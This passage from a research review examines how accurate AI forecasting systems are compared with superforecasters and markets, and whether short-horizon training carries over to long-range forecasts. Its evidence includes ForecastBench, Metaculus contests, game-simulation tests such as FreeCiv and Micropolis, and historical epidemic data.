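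| Larger trained model | 56.4 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.3, with no special training | 48.9 | 57.4 |

The larger trained model beat GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model, at short horizons but lost to it at long ones. A lack of long-horizon practice can't fully explain this, because nearly half of the training tasks were in the longer group. Perhaps GLM-5.3's broader knowledge matters more over several months. But the published scores by horizon don't include the trained models' scores from before training, so training may still have helped them at both ranges. The test also used only cases where the evidence available at the time supported the price move that followed, which makes it easier than real forecasting.

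The closest match to the missing experiment is *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues, 2025), which studied models that predict a physical system one step at a time and use each prediction as the starting point for the next. It proved that models trained on long horizons also forecast well at short ones, while models trained on short horizons make worse long-term predictions. However, training on long horizons makes it harder to reach a good solution. A language model usually answers a ten-year question in one step, so its errors need not build up in the same way, and the proof doesn't establish whether training on short horizons would make its long-term forecasts worse.

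Researchers could run a first version of the experiment with existing data. They could train one model on stock forecasts up to ten trading days ahead and another on the same number of forecasts from the full range of horizons, then test both, and an untrained copy, at 126 days. They could do the same with Forecast-Dojo's events, training on forecasts made in the final week before resolution and testing on those made at least a month ahead. If the model trained on short horizons beat the untrained copy, that would show transfer from days to months, though not from months to decades.

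## How far ahead have AI forecasters been tested on real events?

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Nobody knows how they compare several years ahead, because the questions needed to test this have not resolved yet.

ForecastBench has dataset questions, such as those about monthly protests, and market questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In 2024, Karger and colleagues found that superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 across both kinds. The best language model scored 0.122, about the same as the public's 0.121, even though the model had been given the market prices.

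Two years later the gap had almost closed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the scores of several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several language models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

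Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score against the professionals in each season. A score of zero would mean the teams were equally accurate.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
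| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to be statistically significant. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either team could be a few points better. The best individual professionals still beat every individual bot. Professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten in summer, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

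AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions a season. In September 2026 they took the first two places, the first time an AI had won, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. During the season, Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten.

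Luck plays a large part in such a short contest. An AI system from the forecasting company Preseen came third in spring but was 40th partway through the summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares the Cup to exhibition matches, although de Neufville works with Preseen.

These results are more trustworthy than earlier claims of parity because the newer contests use questions that were still open when the forecasters answered. Most of the earlier claims came from backtests. In a review of the field, Metaculus (2026) did not consider those claims conclusive, partly because of leaked information.

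### Which horizons have scores?

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an outside analysis of ForecastBench's public data, reports that the benchmark's dataset questions reach up to ten years ahead, but that the superforecasters answered only once, on 21 July 2024. The leading Cassi entry is dated 10 May 2026. Each forecast comes due on its date plus the question's horizon.

| Horizon | Superforecasters | Cassi's system |
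|---|---|---|
| 7 days | July 2024 | May 2026 |
| 30 days | August 2024 | June 2026 |
| 90 days | October 2024 | August 2026 |
| 180 days | January 2025 | November 2026 |
| 1 year | July 2025 | May 2027 |
| 3 years | July 2027 | May 2029 |
| 5 years | July 2029 | May 2031 |
| 10 years | July 2034 | May 2036 |

As of early December 2026, the longest forecasts with results are one year ahead for the superforecasters and 180 days ahead for Cassi's system. When the institute announced likely parity on 16 July, only the system's 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts could have come due.

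The institute also reported that 17 AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters on its preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. Entries typically appear there about ten days after their first forecasts, when only the 7-day questions have resolved.

Even the superforecasters' record contains few one-year forecasts. Karger and colleagues first scored 422 of the superforecasters' dataset forecasts, at horizons up to 180 days. By August 2026, 521 had been scored. Most of the additional 99 are probably one-year forecasts, which would make one-year forecasts about a fifth of the total. Karger and colleagues pooled the scores for the first four horizons, and nobody appears to have published ForecastBench scores for each horizon separately, although the data are public.

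The only AI models that answered the same one-year questions as the superforecasters date from 2024. The three-year comparison, due in July 2027, will use the same models, which will be long obsolete by then. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results. If that round took place on schedule, the first three-year comparison with current AI systems will be possible in late 2029.

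Market questions have no fixed horizon, and the ones that resolve quickly get scored first. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions had resolved. ForecastBench provisionally scores open questions against the latest crowd forecast, but that rewards agreement with the crowd even when the crowd is wrong.

Metaculus's contests don't test forecasts any further ahead. Its spring 2026 comparison used questions that resolved between January and May. The Metaculus Cup runs in seasons of about four months, with new questions every week (Metaculus, 2026).

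### Ahead of the market, then behind it

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) breaks down forecasting accuracy by time before resolution. Its test, Prophet Arena, gives language models recent news and current prices for events on Kalshi, a prediction market. The models forecast each event several times before it resolves. Several leading models were more accurate than the market well before resolution, but the market improved faster as the event approached and overtook them.

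The forecasts were made hours or days before the events resolved. The first interval covers the last three hours before resolution, and Yang and colleagues' example of an early forecast is one made a week ahead. About three-quarters of the 1,367 events were sports, and people can sometimes keep trading during a match, so it is unsurprising that the market was more accurate near the end. Yang and colleagues left the last three hours out of their main results. On the remaining forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference too small to show which was more accurate.

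This is mildly encouraging for longer horizons, since reacting quickly to breaking news matters little for a ten-year question. But the models could see the market price and only had to improve on it. Early prices may also be poor if few people have traded yet. Beating them a week before a match is very weak evidence of skill at forecasting a decade ahead.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial reason to doubt that AI has caught up, but some of its objections are sound. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) points out that the resolved questions are mostly those with the shortest horizons, as the dates above confirm.

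Another objection is that today's AI systems and the superforecasters have never answered the same ForecastBench questions. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch quotes the institute confirming this and calls for a contest in which both sides have the same questions, start time and information. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but acknowledges that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time. It also says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

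Metaculus's summer comparison partly answers this objection, because both teams forecast the same events. Hatch replies that Metaculus's professionals are not superforecasters, who work in teams and must answer at least 100 questions before Good Judgment will consider them. That distinction is fair, but Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) itself cites the professionals' large lead over AI, and that lead has almost vanished in the two most recent seasons.

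Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone and under severe time pressure, which is only partly right. Karger and colleagues gave them nine days, and about halfway through let them see one another's forecasts and discuss each question. But only eight people on average answered each question, while Good Judgment normally uses at least 16 and lets them update their forecasts as news arrives. The superforecasters might well have done better under those conditions.

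In April, Good Judgment could cite a clear lead for superforecasters on market questions. They scored 80.3 on the Brier Index (higher is better), and the nearest AI system scored 75.8. By August, the superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi's system had 76.6. The superforecasters' forecasts had not changed. Their index fell, Dominus explains, because ForecastBench rescales scores to reflect the difficulty of all its market questions, which had become harder on average. Scores from different dates are therefore not comparable, but Cassi's system did overtake the superforecasters.

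The most important objection for long horizons is that AI systems may be copying market prices. Forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Dominus calculated that anyone who submitted the price they saw would score 70.9 on market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters showed clear signs of beating it, and neither result would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of entries tested. Cassi's score suggests that its system adds information beyond the price, but the superforecasters also saw and used prices.

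ForecastBench's own baseline models depend heavily on market prices. On market questions, they typically score 68.1 with prices and 51.5 without them, which is barely better than always guessing 50%. These models have no access to news, so a system that can search the web should lose less accuracy without prices. Still, most questions about 2036 have no active market, and it is unclear how much of their accuracy the best systems would keep without one.

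Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times backtest in which an AI system only matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, and that they put the probability of the September 2025 cut at 100% when the market probability was in the low 90s. The two Brier scores for that decision differed by less than 0.01.

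### Three similar answers about 2040

For Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the US rate of respiratory infections, such as the common cold, was to halve by 2040. Some philanthropists had started a project to end these infections. FutureSearch's system answered 7% after five minutes, citing 212 sources, and Preseen's answered 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5–10%, depending on how one read the question.

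FutureSearch's reasons sound sensible. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of vaccine research have failed. The project's own schedule leaves little time for trials and approval before 2040, and many people may not bother with a regular nasal spray to prevent a mild illness.

The agreement rules out some mistakes. If one system had answered 7% and the other 60%, at least one would have been far from the best possible forecast. But comparing forecasts can't reveal an error that all the forecasters share. If each forecast had a shared error of about 10 percentage points and a separate error of about one point, two forecasters would usually be within a point or two of each other, and both would be off by about 10. Averaging in a hundred more forecasts would reduce only the separate errors.

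The three forecasts are likely to share errors, because AI forecasters usually run on one of a few leading language models and can all read the same web pages. FutureSearch's answer also assumes that AI will not transform the pace of progress. If AI greatly speeds up medical research, all three forecasts could be much too low.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one in September.

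Low probabilities can also look closer than they are. Alexander asked the same two systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. Their forecasts were 1% and 2.2%, only 1.2 percentage points apart, but the second is more than twice the first. Alexander supports such a treaty and accepted neither forecast, arguing that the question was unlike those on which AI forecasters have been shown to do well. Support for the treaty may have influenced that judgment, but nobody has the scores to refute it.

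Even the outcome in 2040 will be weak evidence of which forecast was better. Suppose the best possible forecast was 25%. There would then be a 75% chance that the infection rate does not halve, in which case the 7% forecast would get a better Brier score than the 25% one (0.005 against 0.063, where lower is better). We may also be unable to tell whether the rate halved, because the United States does not routinely count colds.

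AI systems' skill on ordinary questions has already failed to carry over to conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at these forecasts about a year earlier. Those systems are now out of date, and the institute is preparing a new test.

### Are people already near the limit?

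Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who are sceptical that superintelligent AI is near, argue that AI has little room to do better than people at forecasting. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, they say that much of the error is unavoidable because events are partly random, and that people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools.

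Kapoor and Narayanan in effect claim that the best human forecasters' own error, the (f − p)² part of the Brier score, is already small. Here f is the forecast and p is the true probability. Nobody can check this claim directly, because p is unknown.

The current scores fit their claim. On Metaculus, the bots' deficit shrank from 20 points to about one, then barely moved. The bots may have reached a ceiling near human level, but they may also still be improving, because the margin of error is about six points and could hide a small gain. Scott Alexander expects the next year to give a good idea of which is right, and the next two years to settle it.

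Two years may not be enough to measure the remaining gains if they are small. The superforecasters' Brier score on their 57 resolved market questions was 0.017 better than the market's, with a margin of error of about the same size. Measuring such a lead to within 0.005 would take roughly 650 questions.

Some evidence counts against a general ceiling at human level. AI entries probably already outperform superforecasters on dataset questions, although many of these concern prices or temperatures, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction is about geopolitics. Subject experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did, so at least some of the superforecasters' error was avoidable.

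None of these scores shows how accurate ten-year forecasts could be. People may be near the limit of accuracy for questions a month ahead because they have had thousands of scored forecasts to learn from, but nobody has had that much practice with distant questions. AI could therefore have more avoidable error to remove at long range, even if the outcomes are less predictable.

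## What happens at long horizons in simulated worlds and historical data?

A simulation can produce a distant outcome in minutes. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute use FreeCiv, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which five computer-controlled civilizations found cities, discover technologies and fight wars. They stop a game at turn 60 and write a report on each civilization's history and present state. A language model reads the report and forecasts, for example, how many cities one civilization will have 150 turns later. The researchers then run the game forward and score the forecast.

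The team published three papers on this work. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, May 2026) reported that more capable models made worse long-range forecasts. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) described the FreeCiv test. A longer paper, also called *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, November 2026), added two more simulators and found that more capable models mostly did better.

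The May and June papers used one continuation of each game. For the November paper, the team replayed each saved game 1,000 times, changing only the random numbers. If a civilization loses a city in 300 of the 1,000 replays, the true probability is 30%, give or take about three percentage points. Nobody knows this probability for a real event. Knowing it for a simulated event lets researchers measure a forecaster's avoidable error, (f − p)², directly. Even a perfect forecaster might not reduce this error to zero, because the replays start from the full saved game and the report omits some information, including the map.

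### Better at 30 turns, worse at 210

Merrill and colleagues tested 28 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, on about 330 questions at each of seven horizons between 30 and 210 turns. For each quantity, the model gave five percentiles, such as the 90th, which the outcome should fall below nine times in ten. The team scored the percentiles with the CRPS, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold.

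They then compared the scores with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks into one scale. A rank correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 that they always forecast worse. The correlation was +0.67 at 30 turns and −0.42 at 210 turns, the longest horizon. The margin of error for the second figure runs from −0.72 to −0.02, so the negative correlation is only just statistically significant.

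Four of the six quantities often fall during a game: treasury, territory, population and number of cities. At 210 turns, more capable models did worse on all four and better on the two that rarely or never fall. Much of the worse performance came from the civilizations' treasuries, which dropped more than 40% from their peak in 91% of cases. Only the treasury result was statistically significant by itself. For the other three together, the correlation between capability and performance was −0.26, which could easily be chance.

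On yes-or-no questions about the same games, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45.

### How a single threshold hides the error

An example shows how both results can be true. A county has 100 measles cases this week, and two people forecast the count 20 weeks from now. The cautious forecaster gives a 50% chance of 50 cases and a 50% chance of 200. The bold forecaster gives a 20% chance of 50, a 70% chance of 200 and a 10% chance of 10,200. The outcome is 200.

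| Score (lower is better) | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score on "more than 100 cases?" | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Brier scores added up over thresholds from 50 to 199 | 37.5 | 6 |
| Brier scores added up over thresholds from 200 to 10,199 | 0 | 100 |
| CRPS | 37.5 | 106 |

The bold forecaster does much better on the single question. It gives a 10% chance of more than 5,000 cases, and the answer is no, so that threshold adds only 0.01 to its CRPS. But CRPS adds up 10,000 such thresholds, and the bold forecaster's total is nearly three times worse.

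Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern when they converted the models' percentiles into yes-or-no forecasts for the four quantities that often fall. The correlation with capability was +0.50 by Brier score and −0.51 by CRPS for the same forecasts. With real measles data, more capable models did better at all nine thresholds tested across the range of actual outcomes. The damaging errors were at thresholds above nearly all of those outcomes.

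The bold forecaster may still be right, though. If one outbreak in ten reached 10,200 cases and the rest reached 200, the bold forecaster would have the lower (better) average CRPS, 906 compared with about 1,038 for the cautious one. The CRPS rewards honest warnings about extreme growth only if the test includes the cases where the growth continues.

### Epidemics and straight lines

To find out what causes the reversal, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics. Cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure cut transmission by 30–70% at some point between day 70 and day 149. The models saw the first 60 days as a list of numbers, with no hint that it was an epidemic, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.62. The upper percentiles of their forecasts kept following the exponential curve long after the measure had cut transmission.

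The control series grew in a straight line before a similar drop. More capable models did better on these (+0.61), and also when the drop was permanent, so a sudden drop alone does not cause the failure. The team did not test explosive growth that continued through the forecast period, where following the curve would presumably have worked.

They also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on the epidemics, using two sizes of the model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training made little difference to the typical error 16 days ahead. At 210 days, it made the error more than ten times larger on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. It never increased the error that much on straight-line series.

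This experiment shows that a change in training can ruin long-range forecasts while leaving short-range ones about as good as before. Developers who checked only the 16-day forecasts would have missed the problem. The experiment doesn't test transfer, though, because post-training is not practice at forecasting.

### House prices, hyperinflation and measles

The historical tests also used bare numbers.

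| Series | Horizon | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | 30–210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas, from December 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12–48 months | −0.59 |
| US measles, 1,339 state seasons from 1928 to 1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| US influenza, recent seasons | Pooled | +0.14 |
| US influenza epidemics, 1919–1951 | Pooled | +0.22 |

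The first three results are weaker evidence than they seem because Merrill and colleagues chose these series for their broken trends. They acknowledge that they can't show how often models would fail this way in use. A test made up only of bubbles that burst favours forecasters who always predict a burst. Measles is a fairer test because the team used every season with enough data and at least a modest outbreak. The correlation for measles was +0.64 at two weeks and fell below zero after about eight weeks.

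Neither influenza result differed significantly from zero. The team attributes this to influenza's less explosive growth. That explanation fits the straight-line control, but the older influenza data had scores from only seven models, too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship.

Telling the models what the data represented had mixed effects. When they were given the country and start date, the COVID-19 correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. This could be memory, since most of the models were trained on text covering the pandemic. Naming the subject also removed the reversal for house prices and weakened it for measles and the artificial epidemics. It made no difference for hyperinflation, even though models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked directly about these episodes. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, wrote that currency reform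 might stabilise them but gave a median about seven million times too high.

A general warning that "the current trend may or may not continue" helped only with house prices.

### Three simulators and 24 newer models

The November paper tested 24 models, including several released after the May study. It used FreeCiv, the city-building game Micropolis (an open version of the original *SimCity*), and Starsim, which simulates a disease spreading among 5,000 people. A simple baseline predicted each quantity by taking its current value and adding the changes seen over the same period in other simulated worlds. These are the results for forecasts of numbers.

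| Simulator | Longest horizon | Correlation with capability | Models that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropolis | 10 game years | +0.82 | 11 of 24 |
| Starsim | 40 days | +0.75 | 19 of 24 |
| FreeCiv | 150 turns | +0.59 | 0 of 24 |

Across all question types combined, including yes-or-no questions, the correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.86. In FreeCiv, more capable models gave better percentile forecasts at every horizon, so the reversal from May did not appear.

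The models' advantage over the baseline still shrank as the horizon lengthened. In Micropolis, the average avoidable error rose from 0.028 at three game years to 0.050 at ten. By my count from Lee and colleagues' scores, 20 of the 24 models beat the baseline at three years, but seven did at ten. Claude Fable, the most accurate model, removed about two-fifths of the baseline's error at three years and a fifth at ten.

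In FreeCiv, the average avoidable error rose from 0.35 at a horizon of 30 turns to 0.82 at 150 turns. Across all horizons, the baseline's error was 0.070 and the best model's was 0.402. The models also did worse than base rates on yes-or-no questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the baselines used complete records of other games, while the models had only the report at turn 60. Most quantities grow strongly after that turn, and cities had hardly begun to change hands by then. The models beat a forecast of no change, so they expected some growth, but usually too little.

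Missing information can't explain the models' errors in Starsim. The report gives the infection rate, the number of contacts and the number of people already infected, and a standard epidemic equation using only those numbers was more accurate than 17 of the 24 models. The models' average error fell slightly at the longer horizon, from 272 people at 20 days to 245 at 40, probably because three of the four outbreaks had largely burned out by then.

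The models forecast rare events poorly in both games. On Micropolis questions with an average true probability of 1.5%, their average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated by less.

### Too high or too low?

The May paper attributes the problem to upper percentiles that are too high once growth breaks, whereas the November paper reports that they are too low. Outcomes should exceed a model's 75th percentile at most 25% of the time, but in FreeCiv 55.8% did so at 150 turns, and even more did at the shorter horizons. Lee and colleagues found the same error in measles forecasts, where 82.3% of outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile at 20 weeks.

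Both papers used the same 1,339 measles seasons, so different epidemics can't explain the conflict between them. An appendix to the May paper resolves much of it by showing that upper percentiles were usually too low in that study too. The average model's 90th percentile should have been above 90% of outcomes, but it was above only 61% in FreeCiv at 210 turns and 21% for measles at 16 weeks. More capable models set it higher and so closer to the right level.

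They could still get worse scores because the November check counts how often a forecast is too low, while the CRPS also depends on how far off it is. At the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 points per case when the forecast is below the outcome and 0.1 points per case when it is above. If the outcome is 1,000 cases, a forecast of 500 gets a penalty of 450 points, and a forecast of one million gets 99,900, which is 222 times as large.

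Overshoots of this size did occur. Five of the 28 models had an average measles error of more than 100,000 cases at 20 weeks, while some of the best averaged about 400 at 16 weeks. High upper percentiles more likely increased error through a few enormous overshoots than through routine seasons, when cases stayed near the middle of the forecast. Merrill and colleagues suggest routine seasons were responsible, but that is hard to reconcile with their own figures, which show that 90% of outcomes at 16 weeks were above the average model's median.

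The measles data also exaggerate how often forecasts are too low. The team used each complete season to choose a starting date before the peak, and left out seasons without a sizeable outbreak. A forecaster at the time could not have known that a peak was still to come. The forecasts began about 12 weeks after a late-summer low, so the outcomes 20 weeks later fell in roughly April, when measles was usually near its yearly high. Many of those outcomes came before cases had clearly stopped rising.

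Labels naming the disease did not fix this error. On a smaller matched set, outcomes exceeded the forecasts' 75th percentile 85.5% of the time without labels and 91.8% with them. The labels may have prevented some absurdly high forecasts while making the ordinary ones too low.

The FreeCiv questions covered different quantities in different papers. The November study's numeric questions left out treasuries, which had contributed most to the reversal in May. In the June paper by Lee and colleagues, about half of treasury outcomes fell below the models' 10th percentile at 180 and 210 turns, so those forecasts were far too high. Forecasts of captured cities and other quantities that grow after turn 60 were mostly too low. The November study also stopped at 150 turns and used newer models, so it doesn't show whether today's models would still fail on treasuries at 210 turns.

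The difference between the two epidemic tests suggests that context matters. In May, models saw unlabelled numbers with no upper limit, and the more capable ones did worse. In Starsim, models saw a report that gave the type of epidemic and a population of 5,000, and the more capable ones did better. Starsim's horizons were also much shorter, which may explain part of the difference.

Greater capability therefore doesn't make long-range forecasts worse in general. The danger is greatest when a model extrapolates explosive growth from numbers alone, and a developer could catch the worst cases by checking forecasts against a physical limit such as population size. Models more often set upper percentiles too low, and they do this at short horizons too.

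### Do game turns stand in for decades?

None of the historical series has a forecast horizon as long as ten years, so in calendar time they are short- and mid-range tests. The longest horizon is 48 months, for hyperinflation, and the measles forecasts cover less than half a year.

These tests look more demanding when the horizon is compared with the length of the history. In the artificial epidemics, forecasts extended 210 days ahead from 60 days of data, 3.5 times the length of the record. By contrast, someone forecasting population 25 years ahead may have a century of data. In the random-walk model of forecast errors, mistakes about the trend matter more than future shocks once the horizon is longer than the history, so success on these tests depends unusually heavily on judging the trend.

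The games are also easier to forecast than real decades because their rules never change. FreeCiv's civilizations can discover only the technologies its designers included, and its rulers follow fixed programs. In June, Lee and colleagues warned that forecasting skill measured in the game may not carry over to worlds with adaptive, human-like opponents.

Models may also know the games from their training text. The November team gave them 206 true-or-false statements about how Micropolis works. Claude Fable got one wrong and declined to answer 8%, but it had also drafted the test. Models that knew more about the game were better at forecasting game events with middling probabilities, even after allowing for general capability. This resembles the nuclear specialists' advantage over generalists at 25 years, except that a model can read Micropolis's source code, which has no equivalent in world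 politics.

Model rankings in the simulations agree fairly well with rankings on real events from Metaculus (a correlation of 0.90) and Prophet Arena (0.86), but the correlation with ForecastBench was only 0.37. Most of this agreement may reflect general capability, and nearly all the real questions were short-range. In the June paper, the correlation between ForecastBench scores and FreeCiv accuracy fell from 0.63 at a horizon of 30 turns to 0.17 at 150, then rose to 0.48 at 210. So models that do well on short-range real questions tend to do well on long-range simulated ones, but not reliably.

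There is no useful human comparison yet. In a pilot, ten people answered 24 questions about two FreeCiv worlds. Their average forecast had an error of 0.154, compared with 0.152 for spreading the probability evenly over all five answer ranges.

### Simulation as a training ground

Outcome-based reinforcement learning lacks a large supply of long-horizon questions that can be answered immediately, which simulations could provide. Replaying ten simulated years in Micropolis takes about a tenth of a second, and Lee and colleagues ran 8,000 FreeCiv replays in about three hours on 27 cloud machines. They propose training models on new worlds, with rewards based on probabilities estimated from the replays.

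This would remove most of the luck from each reward. For events with a true probability of 70%, the average advantage of a 70% forecast over a 90% one reaches twice its standard error only after about 84 real outcomes. With replays, the 90% forecast scores 0.04 points worse than the 70% forecast on every question, so the reward favors the better forecast from the first question.

Lee and colleagues say it "remains to be tested" whether such training would improve forecasts of real events. They also caution that finding the same error in FreeCiv and measles does not show that an improvement in one would carry over to the other.

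The FreeCiv baseline shows why gains in the game may not transfer to real forecasting. A model could cut its error from 0.40 to about 0.07 just by learning how much civilizations usually grow after turn 60, which wouldn't help it forecast real countries. Training on many different simulators would make this shortcut less rewarding. So would hiding some of the rules, which the team suggests as a way to test whether models can work out how an unfamiliar world behaves.

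Researchers could also use simulators to run the missing experiment on transfer across horizons, for example by training a model only on 30-turn questions and testing it on 150-turn questions. Testing it in a simulator it had not trained on would show whether it had learned more than the rules of one game. The same model could then forecast real events over several months, and researchers could store its forecasts for later years until the outcomes are known.

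## What can short-horizon feedback teach about slow change, and what can it not?

Without a direct test of transfer from short-range to long-range questions, the case for or against it rests on argument and indirect evidence.

### The case for transfer

The argument for transfer has four premises:

1. Forecasters need the same basic skills at every horizon.
2. Short-range questions can teach these skills.
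3. Forecasters go on using the skills when the deadline is far away.
4. Weakness in these skills causes much of the error in long-range forecasts.

Forecasting calls for the same basic skills at every horizon. A forecaster asked whether Sweden will adopt the euro by 2040 should take the same steps as one asked whether it will do so by next spring. They should find out how often reluctant countries have adopted the euro and weigh the latest polls. They should also split the question into parts, since a government has to want the euro, voters have to accept it and the economy has to qualify. Then they should state a probability that matches what they know.

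The evidence that people can learn these skills comes mostly from the Good Judgment Project. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides the errors of the project's forecasters into three parts. Noise is variation in forecasts that has nothing to do with the outcome, such as saying 60% one day and 75% the next for no good reason. Bias is a general tendency to put the chance of change too high or too low. The rest of the error comes from missing information. For forecasts made thirty days before resolution, removing all the noise would have cut ordinary forecasters' Brier scores by roughly half. Removing the bias or supplying the missing information would each have cut them by about a quarter.

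For people working alone, nearly all the benefit of the project's training course came from reducing noise in their forecasts. This is encouraging for transfer, because noise makes forecasts worse at any horizon. The reduction in noise also helped more 30 to 60 days before resolution than in the last 30 days. According to slides from INSEAD (2023), Satopää's business school, reducing bias mattered more further from the outcome, while information mattered more close to it. But 60 days is a tiny fraction of ten years. The course also taught its rules directly, so the result doesn't show that people would learn them from scores alone.

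There is less reason to think that forecasters keep using the skills at long range. Karger and colleagues warn that, in a century of research, large transfer has been hard to achieve even between problems that differ only on the surface. Ordinary forecasters can neglect the length of the period a question covers even at short range, as the forecasts about Assad's regime showed.

Noise probably causes a good part of the error in long-range forecasts, which may be why plain averaging worked well in Tetlock's 25-year study. But the further ahead forecasters look, the more information they presumably lack, and practice at stating steadier probabilities can't supply it.

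### What earns a good score on short questions

Satopää and colleagues estimate that only about 19% of the Good Judgment Project's questions ended in a change from the status quo, and most groups of forecasters expected too much change. Someone who always answered 19% would have had a Brier score of about 0.15 (lower is better). Thirty days before resolution, untrained individuals scored 0.21 and trained ones 0.19. Learning to expect less change could therefore have improved forecasters' scores more than the training did.

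A forecaster who has learned that most things stay the same can be badly wrong at longer horizons. If a government has a 19% chance of falling every three months, predicting that it will survive the next quarter will usually be right. But it has a 57% chance of falling within a year and is almost certain to fall within ten. The Good Judgment Project's trainees did not simply learn to expect little change, since the course barely changed their bias. A language model trained only on scores might, because training reinforces whatever improves the reward.

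Skill at reading the latest news also matters less at long range. A report that a minister has lost the support of a coalition partner is excellent evidence about next month but poor evidence about 2036. *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, a developer's account of training language models, reports that training on prices from busy prediction markets quickly improved forecasts on those questions but carried over poorly to others. The developer suspects that the model had learned a shortcut, finding other people's forecasts online instead of reasoning for itself. That shortcut fails on most ten-year questions because few people have forecast them.

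The same developer expects forecasting practice to give models a better long-term picture of the world. Training greatly improved an open model, DeepSeek V3.1, on 100 Metaculus questions from spring 2026, but results on those questions don't test this expectation.

Short questions also make growth look unimportant. Suppose sales of a new product grow by either 2% or 3% a month. Next month's sales will be almost the same either way, but after ten years they will be about 11 times today's level at 2% and 35 times at 3%. If monthly growth typically varies by five percentage points, even two years of results leave the average uncertain by about one point, which is as large as the difference between the two rates.

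Some causes have no effect within a few months. A fall in births this year won't reduce the number of people starting work for nearly two decades, so anticipating that effect won't improve a forecaster's score on questions that resolve next month.

### A risk of 1% a month, or 0.5%?

An error in estimating the chance of a rare event can be harmless at short range and serious at long range. Suppose a certain kind of country has a steady 1% chance of defaulting on its debt each month. One forecaster knows this, and another believes the chance is 0.5%. Both know how to compound a monthly risk.

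| Question | Forecast from 1% a month | Forecast from 0.5% a month | Expected cost of the wrong rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default within 30 days? | 1% | 0.5% | 0.000025 |
| Default within ten years? | 70% | 45% | 0.062 |

The last column shows the expected loss in Brier score, which equals the squared difference between the two forecasts. The same mistake about the world produces a loss about 2,500 times as large on the ten-year question.

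On most of the 30-day questions, the forecaster who wrongly says 0.5% scores better than one who correctly says 1%. In the 99 cases out of 100 with no default, the 0.5% forecast scores better by 0.000075. In the one case with a default, the 1% forecast scores better by 0.0099, which outweighs the 99 small losses, but not by much. Someone who says 60% when the true chance is 70% loses 0.01 per question on average, 400 times as much as the forecaster with the wrong default rate. Practice on short questions will therefore correct errors in the middle of the scale long before it corrects this one.

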